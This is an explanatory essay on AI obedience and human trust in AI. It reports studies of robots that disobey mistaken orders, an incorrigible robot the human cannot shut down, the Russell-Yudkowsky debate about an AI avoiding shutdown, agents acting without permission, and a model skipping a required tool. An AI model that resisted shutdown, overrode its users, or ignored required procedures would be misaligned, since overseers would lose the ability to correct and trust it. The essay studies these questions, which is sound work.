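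An assistant has most reason to withhold its view on contested moral questions. If a user wants help planning a dinner and the assistant thinks eating meat is wrong, it knows no relevant fact that she doesn't and has no record of being right that she could check. It is also having the same conversation with a large part of the population, and the dialogues suggest it could change many of their minds. If she asks what it thinks, it should tell her, along with the best argument against its view.

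## Mistaken orders: when an AI should act on its own belief

An assistant that argues with its user still leaves the decision to her, but one that carries out her orders must also choose how to act. Suppose she tells it to delete a folder, and it believes she has confused that folder with another. It can obey, warn her, refuse, or delete the folder it thinks she meant.

An AI that always obeyed would sometimes harm its user. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should give up control when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

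### What a robot gains by disobeying

In one model, a woman and a robot both want whatever is best for her, but only she knows her goals. In each round she orders an action, sometimes the wrong one, and the robot decides what to do. It learns her goals from her orders by inverse reinforcement learning, assuming that the better an action is for her, the more likely she is to order it.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it does what a person orders. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward, on average, the person gets from the robot's action than she would have got from the one she ordered. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

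Suppose a woman always wants the same coffee, either regular or decaf, but she is half asleep and presses the wrong button one morning in ten. Her machine initially considers both equally likely. On the first morning it is 90% sure that she wants what she pressed, so it obeys. If she presses regular on the first two mornings and decaf on the third, the odds are 9 to 1 that she wants regular, so the machine makes regular.

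Among 1,000 such women, the machine would disobey 90 on the third morning. It would correct 81 slips and give the wrong coffee to nine women who had slipped on both earlier mornings. So 972 would get the right coffee, compared with 900 if the machine always obeyed.

By Theorem 1, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one in any round. This robot works out how good each action would be for the user, averaged over the goals she might have in light of her orders so far, and picks the best. Obeying is always an option, so the robot disobeys only when it expects another action to be better for her, even after counting her latest order as evidence.

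Theorem 3 shows that the best robot always obeys its user if and only if she is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, each order rules out every goal for which some other action would have been better. Her latest order is then best for every goal that remains possible, so it is also best on average. If she makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns her goals well enough to recognise them, and in the long run it obeys only the orders that are right. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by not always obeying, but it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of her goals.

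### When the robot is wrong about her

These theorems assume that the robot has a correct model of her. Suppose now that the woman wants regular coffee on most days but decaf after a bad night, which happens one day in five. She still presses the wrong button a tenth of the time. One machine has access to her sleep tracker and considers that sleep might matter. Another assumes that she always wants the same drink. After many mornings, they would settle into these habits:

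| Machine | Follows her order | Makes the right drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always obeys | 100% | 90% |
| Takes her sleep into account | 90% | 100% |
| Assumes she always wants the same drink | 74% | 80% |

The last machine learns that she usually orders regular, so it treats every order for decaf as a mistake. It disobeys too often and does worse than a machine that can't learn. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where robots whose models left out things the person cared about obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than obedient robots.

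Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A coffee machine whose model includes the weather will make decaf the first time its user orders it on a rainy morning, in case she likes decaf when it rains. It will eventually learn what she wants, but more slowly than a machine with the correct model.

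A robot whose model of human preferences is too narrow may refuse even its user's first order. If it assumes that people care only about how much a journey costs and how long it takes, it won't take a slower, more expensive road, however good the user's reason for choosing it.

The robot can also be wrong about how often its user presses the wrong button. Suppose the designers told the coffee machine that 95% of people want regular, and she presses decaf on the first morning. If the machine thinks she presses the wrong button one time in ten, it is still 68% sure that she wants regular, and it disobeys. If it thinks she does so one time in 100, it is 84% sure that she wants decaf, and it obeys. A simpler robot that ignores the designers' prior and picks whichever goals make her orders most probable would obey either way. Milli and colleagues prove that the simpler robot is at least as obedient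 to the first order as any other robot of this type, and that misjudging how often she makes mistakes doesn't change its actions. They suggest that it may be safer than the theoretically best robot.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. This seems right, because a robot that considers too many things a person might care about only wastes some time, while one that leaves out something important may never recover. The evidence is limited to proofs and simulated people, though, and real people's mistakes are less regular.

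One proposed check has the robot obey the first few orders (ten in the simulation) and work out, for each, whether it would have obeyed had that been the only order it had seen. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. But it wouldn't catch a coffee machine whose model leaves out the user's sleep, because an order for decaf makes sense on its own.

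*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse case, in which a robot can't tell two actions apart and always performs the bad one when it intends either. The robot passes the check because it predicts the human's orders perfectly, but then it does the wrong thing forever. If the good action was shutting down, the human can't turn the robot off.

### A robot that thinks it has finished learning

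The machine that ignores sleep becomes more confident as it learns. After 100 mornings, with 74 orders for regular and 26 for decaf, she would have to order decaf 48 times in a row to bring it back to even odds. By then the machine gives her protests almost no weight as evidence.

AI safety researchers disagree about a more general form of this problem. Stuart Russell, one of Milli's co-authors, proposes building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want. If a person reaches for the off switch, the system should take this as a sign that it is doing something wrong and let her press it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the AI would do better to avoid being switched off until it has learned all it can about her goals, and then act on what it has learned. If its way of learning was flawed, it will have settled on the wrong goals and have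 no further reason to listen to her. It may also foresee this and start resisting earlier.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is uncertain only about the colour. Once they tell it the colour, it no longer needs them.

The post also reports Russell's replies, in which he argues that this can happen only if the designers gave the AI a prior that rules out what people really want. An AI with a broader prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it had more to learn. If its final estimate of people's goals were slightly wrong, but close enough to give them 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

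Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule anyone can now write down would end up far from what people value. According to the post, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct.

The coffee machine example suggests that it could, even without a prior as strange as the one about paperclips, because people can leave sleep out without deciding that it doesn't matter. But Yudkowsky's further claim that every known rule would go badly wrong is much stronger, and he doesn't prove it in this exchange. Russell can also point to the result about superfluous features, since a robot that considers more possibilities tends to obey more.

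A robot can stop deferring even when its prior is reasonable. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The robot thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 90% chance that she says yes, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

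Suppose there is a small chance ε that her answer is misleading, perhaps because the robot mishears her or because she doesn't know what she would enjoy. If the robot has to act on her answer, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε passes about 1.2%, the robot does better to book without asking. That may be harmless for hotels, but Neth points out that the same reasoning would apply to a permanent change to the environment. Whether acting without asking is acceptable depends on the robot's prior, but the original idea was that designers wouldn't have to get things like the prior exactly right.

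Carey's remedy is a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs. In one of his examples, there is a 10% chance that a programming error makes the robot count a harm as a benefit. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. She loses 50 one time in 20, or 2.5 on average, and since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, she can't expect a net gain.

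An ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop on command, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This still fails if the robot can find a way around the switch. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and that a robot has no incentive to avoid, but he doesn't show how to build one.

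### The File Deletion game

In Milli's model, the robot's only advantage is that it can spot the woman's slips. But an AI often has evidence she lacks, so she may give a bad order without making any mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this with a user who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

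| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. She and the AI want the same thing, and both reason perfectly.

Suppose the AI always asks the user "Shall I run the code?" and she can answer only yes or no. With version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she says no. With version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The average payoff is 1.

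The AI can do better by running the version 1.0 code without asking, which is worth 1 on average because the worst that can happen is that the files stay. It then asks only about the version 2.0 code. The user says yes if she has version 2.0, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that the two can't do better if the AI can communicate only by asking for permission. So even an AI that wants exactly what a perfectly rational user wants may have reason to act without her approval.

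If the AI can also say which version the code is for, she will approve it exactly when it suits her computer, and the average rises to 2.

| What the AI does | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Always runs the code | 0.5 |
| Always asks for a bare yes or no | 1 |
| Runs the code for version 1.0 and asks about the other | 1.75 |
| Says which version the code is for, then asks | 2 |

When an AI believes an order is mistaken, sharing its evidence with the user works better than silently deferring or silently acting on its own belief. Each of them knows something the other needs, and either silent course leaves some of that knowledge unused.

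Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if an AI can communicate everything it has observed, always leaving the decision to the user is among the best policies. The reverse also holds. If she tells the AI that she has version 2.0, it can decide for itself and they still earn 2. The model gives no reason to prefer one arrangement, but the ways a robot can be wrong about a person do. If the AI underestimates how much she minds a crash, it may decide badly with all the facts in front of it. If it gives her the facts, she decides according to how much she actually minds. (Whether she would be wise to let it decide for her anyway depends on how far she can trust it.)

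When the user sees only part of the evidence, giving her more information can mean that the AI should ask her less often. In a variant of the game there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the user can see only the first digit of her version, the AI should always ask. When she can see the whole number, it should run one type without asking. Her better information lets her give a useful answer about the other type, but only if she knows the AI is asking about that type. She can infer this from being asked only if the AI never asks about the first type. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the AI send one more possible message makes it go from always asking to almost never asking.

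They leave out the burden of being asked, which matters for someone who gets 50 questions a day. In the original game, a full explanation is worth giving for both kinds of code only if each interruption lowers her payoff by less than 0.5, half the loss from an attempt that leaves the files in place. If an interruption lowers it by more, the AI should explain and ask about the code that might crash her computer, and run the other code without asking. She could also make the questions unnecessary by telling the AI her version once.

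### Declining, warning and acting against an order

A guide dog can't explain what it has seen, so when its handler tells it to step in front of a car, it refuses to move. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this as a game in which a leader suggests actions and a follower may disobey to prevent harm. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that AI teammates should also be free to disobey when necessary, especially where their judgement is better than a human's. Unlike a guide dog, though, an AI system can usually explain its reasons.

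Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that when there is cause to question an order, a machine should check whether the order is possible, safe, permitted by law and ethics, and efficient. If the order fails a check, the machine declines and must explain why. The user can sometimes override the objection.

| Reason for declining | Can the user override it? |
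| --- | --- |
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has something more important to do, or another machine will do it | In an emergency |

To override a machine's objection, a person must show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection is legal or ethical, she must also discuss it with the machine first. The proposal comes from a position paper, so nobody has yet tested whether people would use the override wisely or just click through it.

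Some details of the rules proposed by Slavkovik and colleagues are doubtful. The rules don't let a user insist on an order that endangers bystanders, partly because bystanders can't consent to the danger. But one of their examples of an unethical order is to send phishing emails, and the rules would let a user insist on that if she accepted liability, even though the recipients wouldn't have consented either.

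They also seem inconsistent about danger to the user. They argue that a blind owner shouldn't be able to order a robot guide dog in front of a car that is running a red light, but also that people should be able to override objections about their own safety. Both judgements make sense if the override depends on what the owner knows. She can accept the risk of a difficult path once the robot has described it, but if she ordered the robot to cross before she knew about the car, she hasn't accepted the risk of being hit.

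A refusal that a user can override works much like a warning, but if she does nothing, the assistant may go ahead after a warning and won't after a refusal. Suppose that deleting the wrong folder would do her 100 units of harm, refusing a correct order would do 10, and making her read a warning would do 1. Suppose also that when she is mistaken, she ignores the warning one time in ten. The assistant should then obey without comment if the chance that she is mistaken is below about 1%, warn her if it is between 1% and 45%, and decline if it is higher. The right choice depends on both the assistant's confidence and how bad each mistake would be.

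Acting against an order means doing something other than what the user ordered, such as deleting the folder the assistant thinks she meant. This needs a much better justification than declining the order does, because if the assistant is wrong, the user loses a folder she never asked it to touch. Unlike the Lunar Lander system, an assistant that deletes folders has time to explain its objection first.

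AI agents already disobey in small ways without telling anyone. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a model that is told to use a calculator but does simple arithmetic itself, perhaps to save time. Even if the answer is right and skipping the calculator can seem sensible, the developer may have required it so that someone could check the work later, and the model may not know that. The paper suggests that developers separate the rules an agent must follow from those that are only advice.

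The coffee machine could also ask her. Suppose it still assumes that she always wants the same drink, but whenever she presses decaf it asks "You usually have regular. Decaf today?" and follows her answer. If she answers correctly, she gets the right coffee on 98% of mornings, compared with 80% when the machine overruled her. It has to ask on about one morning in four, and it doesn't need to know that she slept badly.

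## Total trust: when a user should rely on an AI that disagrees

When a coffee machine asks a woman "Are you sure?", the question is useful because she knows which coffee she wants. An AI may have much better information than she does about the radon in her basement, and in that case asking her the same question won't produce a useful answer. She might do better to let the AI decide, even though she disagrees with it.

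Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat relying on an AI as a choice the user makes before she knows what it believes. She has credences about the world and about what credences the AI will have. Her choice depends on how accurate the AI is, how close its values are to hers, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it but not to her. People already make such choices about each other, as when they let financial advisers invest their money while wishing the fees were lower.

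### Valuing an AI and trusting it

Suppose that the AI wants exactly what the user wants. Herrmann and colleagues say that she values the AI if, for every possible decision, she expects its choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. Total trust is about beliefs instead. She totally trusts the AI if, whenever she learns that it expects a quantity to be at least t, she expects the same:

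E_user[ X | E_AI[X] ≥ t ] ≥ t

Total trust requires this to hold for every quantity X and every number t. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proves that a user should let the AI make every decision if and only if she totally trusts it.

The reason is easy to see with two options. Suppose total trust fails, and tickets that the AI expects to be worth at least 0.80 are worth 0.60 on average. Then the user shouldn't let it decide whether to buy them at 0.80. Choosing between two options amounts to deciding whether to swap one for the other. If she totally trusts the AI, then whenever it expects to gain from the swap, so does she, and she is happy to let it choose. The theorem extends this to any number of options.

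Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two possible states, say high and low radon. The user gives each a probability of 50%. If radon is high, the AI will be 80% sure that it is high. If radon is low, the AI will be 90% sure that it is low. The user has to bet on one state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong.

If she chooses for herself, she expects to make 0 from either bet. If radon is high, the AI expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on high, so it bets on high. If radon is low, the AI expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from betting on low, so it bets on low. The AI wins in both cases, so letting it decide is worth 1.

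She still shouldn't adopt its credence. The AI says 80% only when radon is high, so if she hears "80%" she can be certain that it is high. An older principle called Reflection tells her to adopt an expert's credence whenever she learns it, which here would leave her less sure than she should be. Dorst and colleagues argue that Reflection fails for modest experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference. The AI in the example is modest, since it gives a 20% chance to a state in which it would have had quite different credences. With total trust, she can rely on a modest expert without copying its numbers.

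Whether an AI deserves total trust depends on the user as well as the AI. Suppose a user is already 95% sure that radon is high, and she can buy a ticket for 0.85 that pays 1 if it is. She expects to gain 0.10 by buying it. The AI is never more than 80% sure, so it would always turn the ticket down. It therefore doesn't deserve her total trust, though it deserves that of a user who is 50% sure.

### Correcting an overconfident forecast

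Suppose an AI forecasts a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and a 10% chance on the other half. It rains on 60% of the days with a 90% forecast and on 40% of the days with a 10% forecast. The user knows only that it rains half the time.

Someone sells a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if it rains. The AI buys one whenever it says 90%, because it expects to gain 0.10, and it loses 0.20 on average. Total trust fails. But the AI still knows more than the user does, because its forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones. If she has kept a record, she can read its 90% as 60% and its 10% as 40%. Her average gain per day would be:

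| Ticket price | She decides at 50% | The AI decides | She corrects the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

If every price between 0 and 1 were equally likely, she would make 0.125 a day by ignoring the AI, 0.085 by letting it decide, and 0.130 by correcting its forecasts. So she does worse by adopting the forecasts than by ignoring them, and only slightly better by correcting them.

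Trust fails here partly because 90% is the AI's highest forecast. Suppose that for every day the AI said 90%, there were three days when it said 100% and it always rained. The AI would then lose 0.20 on one ticket and gain 0.20 on each of the other three, so she would rather let it buy tickets at 0.80 than never buy them, even though its 90% forecasts would be as wrong as before. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecaster called Alice who says 75% when the listener's best estimate after hearing her is 70%. Whatever the stakes, he does better to let Alice decide than to decide without her, but he does best if he hears her forecast and then uses 70% to decide for himself.

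### When the AI wants something different

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a user should let an AI make every decision only if learning exactly what it believes and wants would lead her to agree with its preferences between any two options. This comes close to requiring that its values match hers exactly, and few users can assume that they do. The proof assumes that a very wide range of decisions could come up and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, which rules out modest experts.

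The wide range matters because a single possible disagreement is enough to rule out total trust. Suppose there is one situation in which the AI would prefer option A and she would prefer option B. Then she could face a choice between two options whose results differ only in that situation. Letting the AI choose would matter only where she thinks it chooses badly, so she would rather choose herself.

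The woman and the AI disagreed in this way about the radon fan. She counts a missed case of high radon as twice as bad as an unneeded fan, and the AI counts it as nine times as bad. So whenever the chance of high radon is between 10% and 33%, the AI will buy a fan that she wouldn't want, even if its credence is accurate.

### Relying on the AI for some decisions

She doesn't have to let the AI make every decision, though. Suppose it only chooses whether to buy fans for the 2,000 houses in the earlier example, 100 of which have high radon, and it can read the same detector. Suppose also that each unneeded fan is a loss of 1 and each missed case is a loss of 2. Without the detector, she would buy no fans, and the 100 missed cases would be a loss of 200. The AI would buy fans for the 190 houses where the detector fired. Of these, 95 wouldn't need one, and it would miss five cases, for a total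 loss of 105.

The different values of the AI and its user do no harm here because this detector always leaves the AI with a probability of 50% or 0.28%, and the two would make the same choice at either probability.

Suppose the detector is worse and fires in 20% of the houses without high radon, instead of 5%. A house where it fires then has a 20% chance of high radon, and at that probability the AI would buy a fan but she wouldn't. The AI would buy 475 fans, 380 of them unneeded, for a total cost of 390. She would be better off with no detector and no AI. The AI and its values haven't changed, so a user needs to know which decisions it will face before deciding whether to rely on it.

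An AI's credences can also be poor in general but good enough for one kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues describe an AI that forecasts either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. The user's own credence is 50%, but hearing 60% would make her certain of rain, and hearing 40% would make her certain of no rain. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains. If it costs between 0.40 and 0.60, the AI buys it only on rainy days. At any other price, the AI does what she would have done without its forecast, so she can't lose by letting it decide whether to buy. She would still disagree with the AI if she heard its forecast. At a price of 0.90, for example, she would want the ticket after hearing 60%, but the AI wouldn't buy it.

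*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) distinguishes local total trust, which concerns one quantity, from global total trust, which concerns all quantities. The user here has local trust in the AI about rain, which she could have without knowing how well it judges radon levels.

Even in a limited domain, better information may not make up for different values. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before he decides. If he shared her values, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 on average. But he privately gets either 4 more or 3 less than she does from an opened box, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens bad boxes and leaves good ones shut. Over the 12 cases they list, his choices earn her an average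 of 1.92, which is less than 2, so she should decide for herself.

Whether to rely on someone can also depend on what they can do. In a version where Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, she can reach three boxes and he can reach those three and two better ones. He earns 1.9 per box on average and she earns 0.67, so she would still gain by relying on him if he charged a fee of 1 per box. For the same reason, an AI that can do things its user can't may be worth relying on even if its values differ somewhat from the user's. But its abilities may also take it into situations the user would have done better to avoid, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

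### What the user needs to know

All this assumes that both parties are Bayesians who choose whatever they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, especially of neural networks, but argue that the theory still gives a standard to aim at. They also argue that if handing over every decision to a transparent Bayesian AI requires near-perfect alignment, handing them over to an opaque one must be at least as hard.

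That seems a good defence of the negative result, but it doesn't help the positive ones. The fan calculation relies on the AI buying a fan exactly when its credence justifies it. The weaker language models that Smolin and Wilder tested didn't reliably act on their credences, so a user could be right to trust such a model's probabilities but wrong to let it act on them. A record of a model's past answers is also less useful because its probabilities can change from one conversation to the next.

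The user also has to judge how accurate the AI is. In the rain example, she needs to know that it rains on 60% of the days when the AI says 90%. Suppose she has seen ten such days and it rained on six of them. If the true figure were 90%, she would see six or fewer rainy days only about 1% of the time, so she can already tell that the AI is overconfident. But she can't tell how much to correct it, because the true figure could easily be 45% or 75%. After 100 such days, she would know it to within about ten percentage points.

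A user has no track record to go by if a question comes up only once. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn by experience, sometimes letting the AI decide and sometimes deciding herself. In their preliminary simulations, this led to the better arrangement when payoffs didn't vary too much. They note that the method helps less as the stakes rise. Trial and error would be a poor way to decide, for example, whether an AI should run a power station.

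### Agreeing without a common prior

So far, the user has either let the AI decide or adjusted its forecast on her own. The two could also talk until they agree. By Aumann's theorem, they will end up agreeing if they are Bayesians with the same prior, but there is little reason to expect a person and a language model to meet that condition. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) found in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* that a much weaker condition is enough.

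Their example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than she has seen, but she can observe things that are hard to give it as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the model makes a prediction about a new case, the doctor replies with hers, the model revises its own, and so on until the two predictions are close. Then they learn what happened to the patient.

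Collina and colleagues require each party to be "conversation calibrated." In the rain example, it should rain on 60% of the days when the AI said 90% and the user answered 60%. Her answers must match the frequency of rain in this way for every pair of numbers and every round of the conversation, and so must the AI's replies to her. Neither party needs a prior or a theory of how the other thinks, though Bayesians with a correct prior meet the condition automatically.

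Predictions that meet this condition can't keep differing widely for long. On the days when the AI says 90% and she answers 60%, the event happens 60% of the time because she is calibrated. The AI's average squared error is then 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, and hers is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6. Whenever a calibrated party answers with a different number, the average squared error falls by the square of the difference. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so the number of large disagreements is limited.

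The user and the AI need at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds of conversation to bring their predictions within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days, which matches Aaronson's result for Bayesians with a common prior. Every large disagreement that prolongs the conversation also makes the predictions more accurate.

In another version, the doctor doesn't have to give probabilities, which is useful because few doctors could give one for each of 50 possible outcomes. Each party says only which treatment it would choose, and they stop when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, where ε now measures how much worse the other's choice may be. With both tolerances at 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000, and it doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes.

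Collina and colleagues show how to make any predictive model approximately conversation calibrated, whoever it is talking to. There is no such procedure for the doctor, who has to be calibrated without one. The guarantee covers a long run of cases in which the outcome becomes known after each one. It doesn't apply to a single question unless both parties are Bayesians with the same prior.

Agreement also doesn't mean that the user and the AI have used everything they know. In the file deletion game, each knows one of the two version numbers. If they exchange only predictions, both say the code has a 50% chance of working, so they agree at once, although together they know for certain whether it would work.

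### The cost of agreeing about many things

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much humans and AIs must communicate to reach agreement when they start with different priors and must agree on many things. The model has N parties, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as how honest or harmless an answer is. The parties must come within ε of each other on the expected value of every objective, with high probability.

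Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any procedure that gets N parties to agree to within ε on M objectives needs at least M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, two parties who want to agree to within 0.01 would need about 27 bits per objective. Ten objectives would need 270 bits, less than a line of text, and a million would need 27 million bits, about as much text as *War and Peace*.

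The work required grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, but that number could become unmanageable. If people wanted a separate objective for every combination of 30 yes-or-no features of a situation, there would be over a billion objectives. Nayebi concludes that developers should settle on a small set of objectives that people agree on, and concentrate on the situations where safety is most at stake. This seems sensible, but the result is about the worst case. Many human values are related, so an AI that learns how someone feels about one lie can probably infer a lot about how she feels about the next.

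Having different priors adds to the communication needed. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives a limit on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages for two parties and one objective, where D is the number of possible states of the world. Aaronson's limit for people with a common prior does not include D. Nayebi's parties first have to exchange enough messages to find a prior that fits what both of them now believe. They also need to know what evidence the other might have, which is demanding for someone using a chatbot.

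The upper limits on how long agreement can take are much higher for parties with limited computing power. Even for two parties with a common prior who want only rough agreement on one objective, Nayebi's limit is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. But that limit is for one procedure, designed to make the parties hard to distinguish from perfect Bayesians, so it doesn't show that ordinary agreement takes that long. The method of Collina and colleagues takes much less time because it isn't designed to imitate a Bayesian.

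### What people do with an AI's advice

Both total trust and conversation calibration require the user to respond to the AI in the right way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested how people do respond ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice). Each of 377 Americans saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An image classifier, which participants knew as the AI Assistant, then gave one of two assessments, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

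The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, counting any probability above 50% as a yes. The AI's recommendations were more accurate than the first answers of 98.4% of participants and the revised answers of 91%, so nearly all of them would have done better to let it decide. But they left their answers unchanged 78.6% of the time, though in many of those cases the AI had agreed with them.

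When the AI contradicted someone who was nearly certain, the average change was large. One can compare it with the change Bayes' rule would give, based on how often the AI gave each recommendation for people over and under 21.

| Average answer before | The AI's advice | Bayes' rule gives | Average answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | Over 21 | about 7% | 31.8% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | about 91% | 77.6% |

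People who were unsure moved much less. Those who started between 40% and 50% rose by only about eight percentage points when the AI said "Over 21", although by Bayes' rule someone at 45% should have risen to about 69%. So participants seem to have moved too far when they were nearly certain and not far enough when they were unsure.

The comparison assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to what the participant noticed in the photograph, which can't be quite right because both were looking at the same face. Kovach and colleagues point out that without this assumption, Bayes' rule allows almost any change from an answer between 0 and 100%, but none from exactly 0% or 100%. They conclude that the large moves away from extreme answers don't fit any Bayesian account. A simple rule fits the averages better. Under this rule, participants keep their answer if the AI agrees and move it about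 56% of the way towards 50% if it disagrees.

The large moves may have been wise, though. The median participant's first answers had a mean squared error of 0.267, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. People who said 2% were evidently too sure, and perhaps the AI's disagreement made them realise it. Someone who knows she tends to be overconfident should revise her view a lot when a better judge contradicts her.

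The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for each age group. This made almost no difference to how they revised their answers or to how accurate they later thought the AI was (68% on average, compared with 67% for the other participants). Professionals may not do much better. Kovach and colleagues cite a study by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

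A participant needed to know how often the AI was right when it disagreed with her, rather than its overall accuracy of 76%. Out of every 1,000 participant answers, about 375 were on the opposite side of 50% from the AI's. Given the overall accuracy of the participants and the AI, the AI must have been right in about 260 of those cases, or 69%. That figure was probably lower when the participant was nearly certain and higher when she was guessing, and an AI that kept a record of her answers could have given her both figures.
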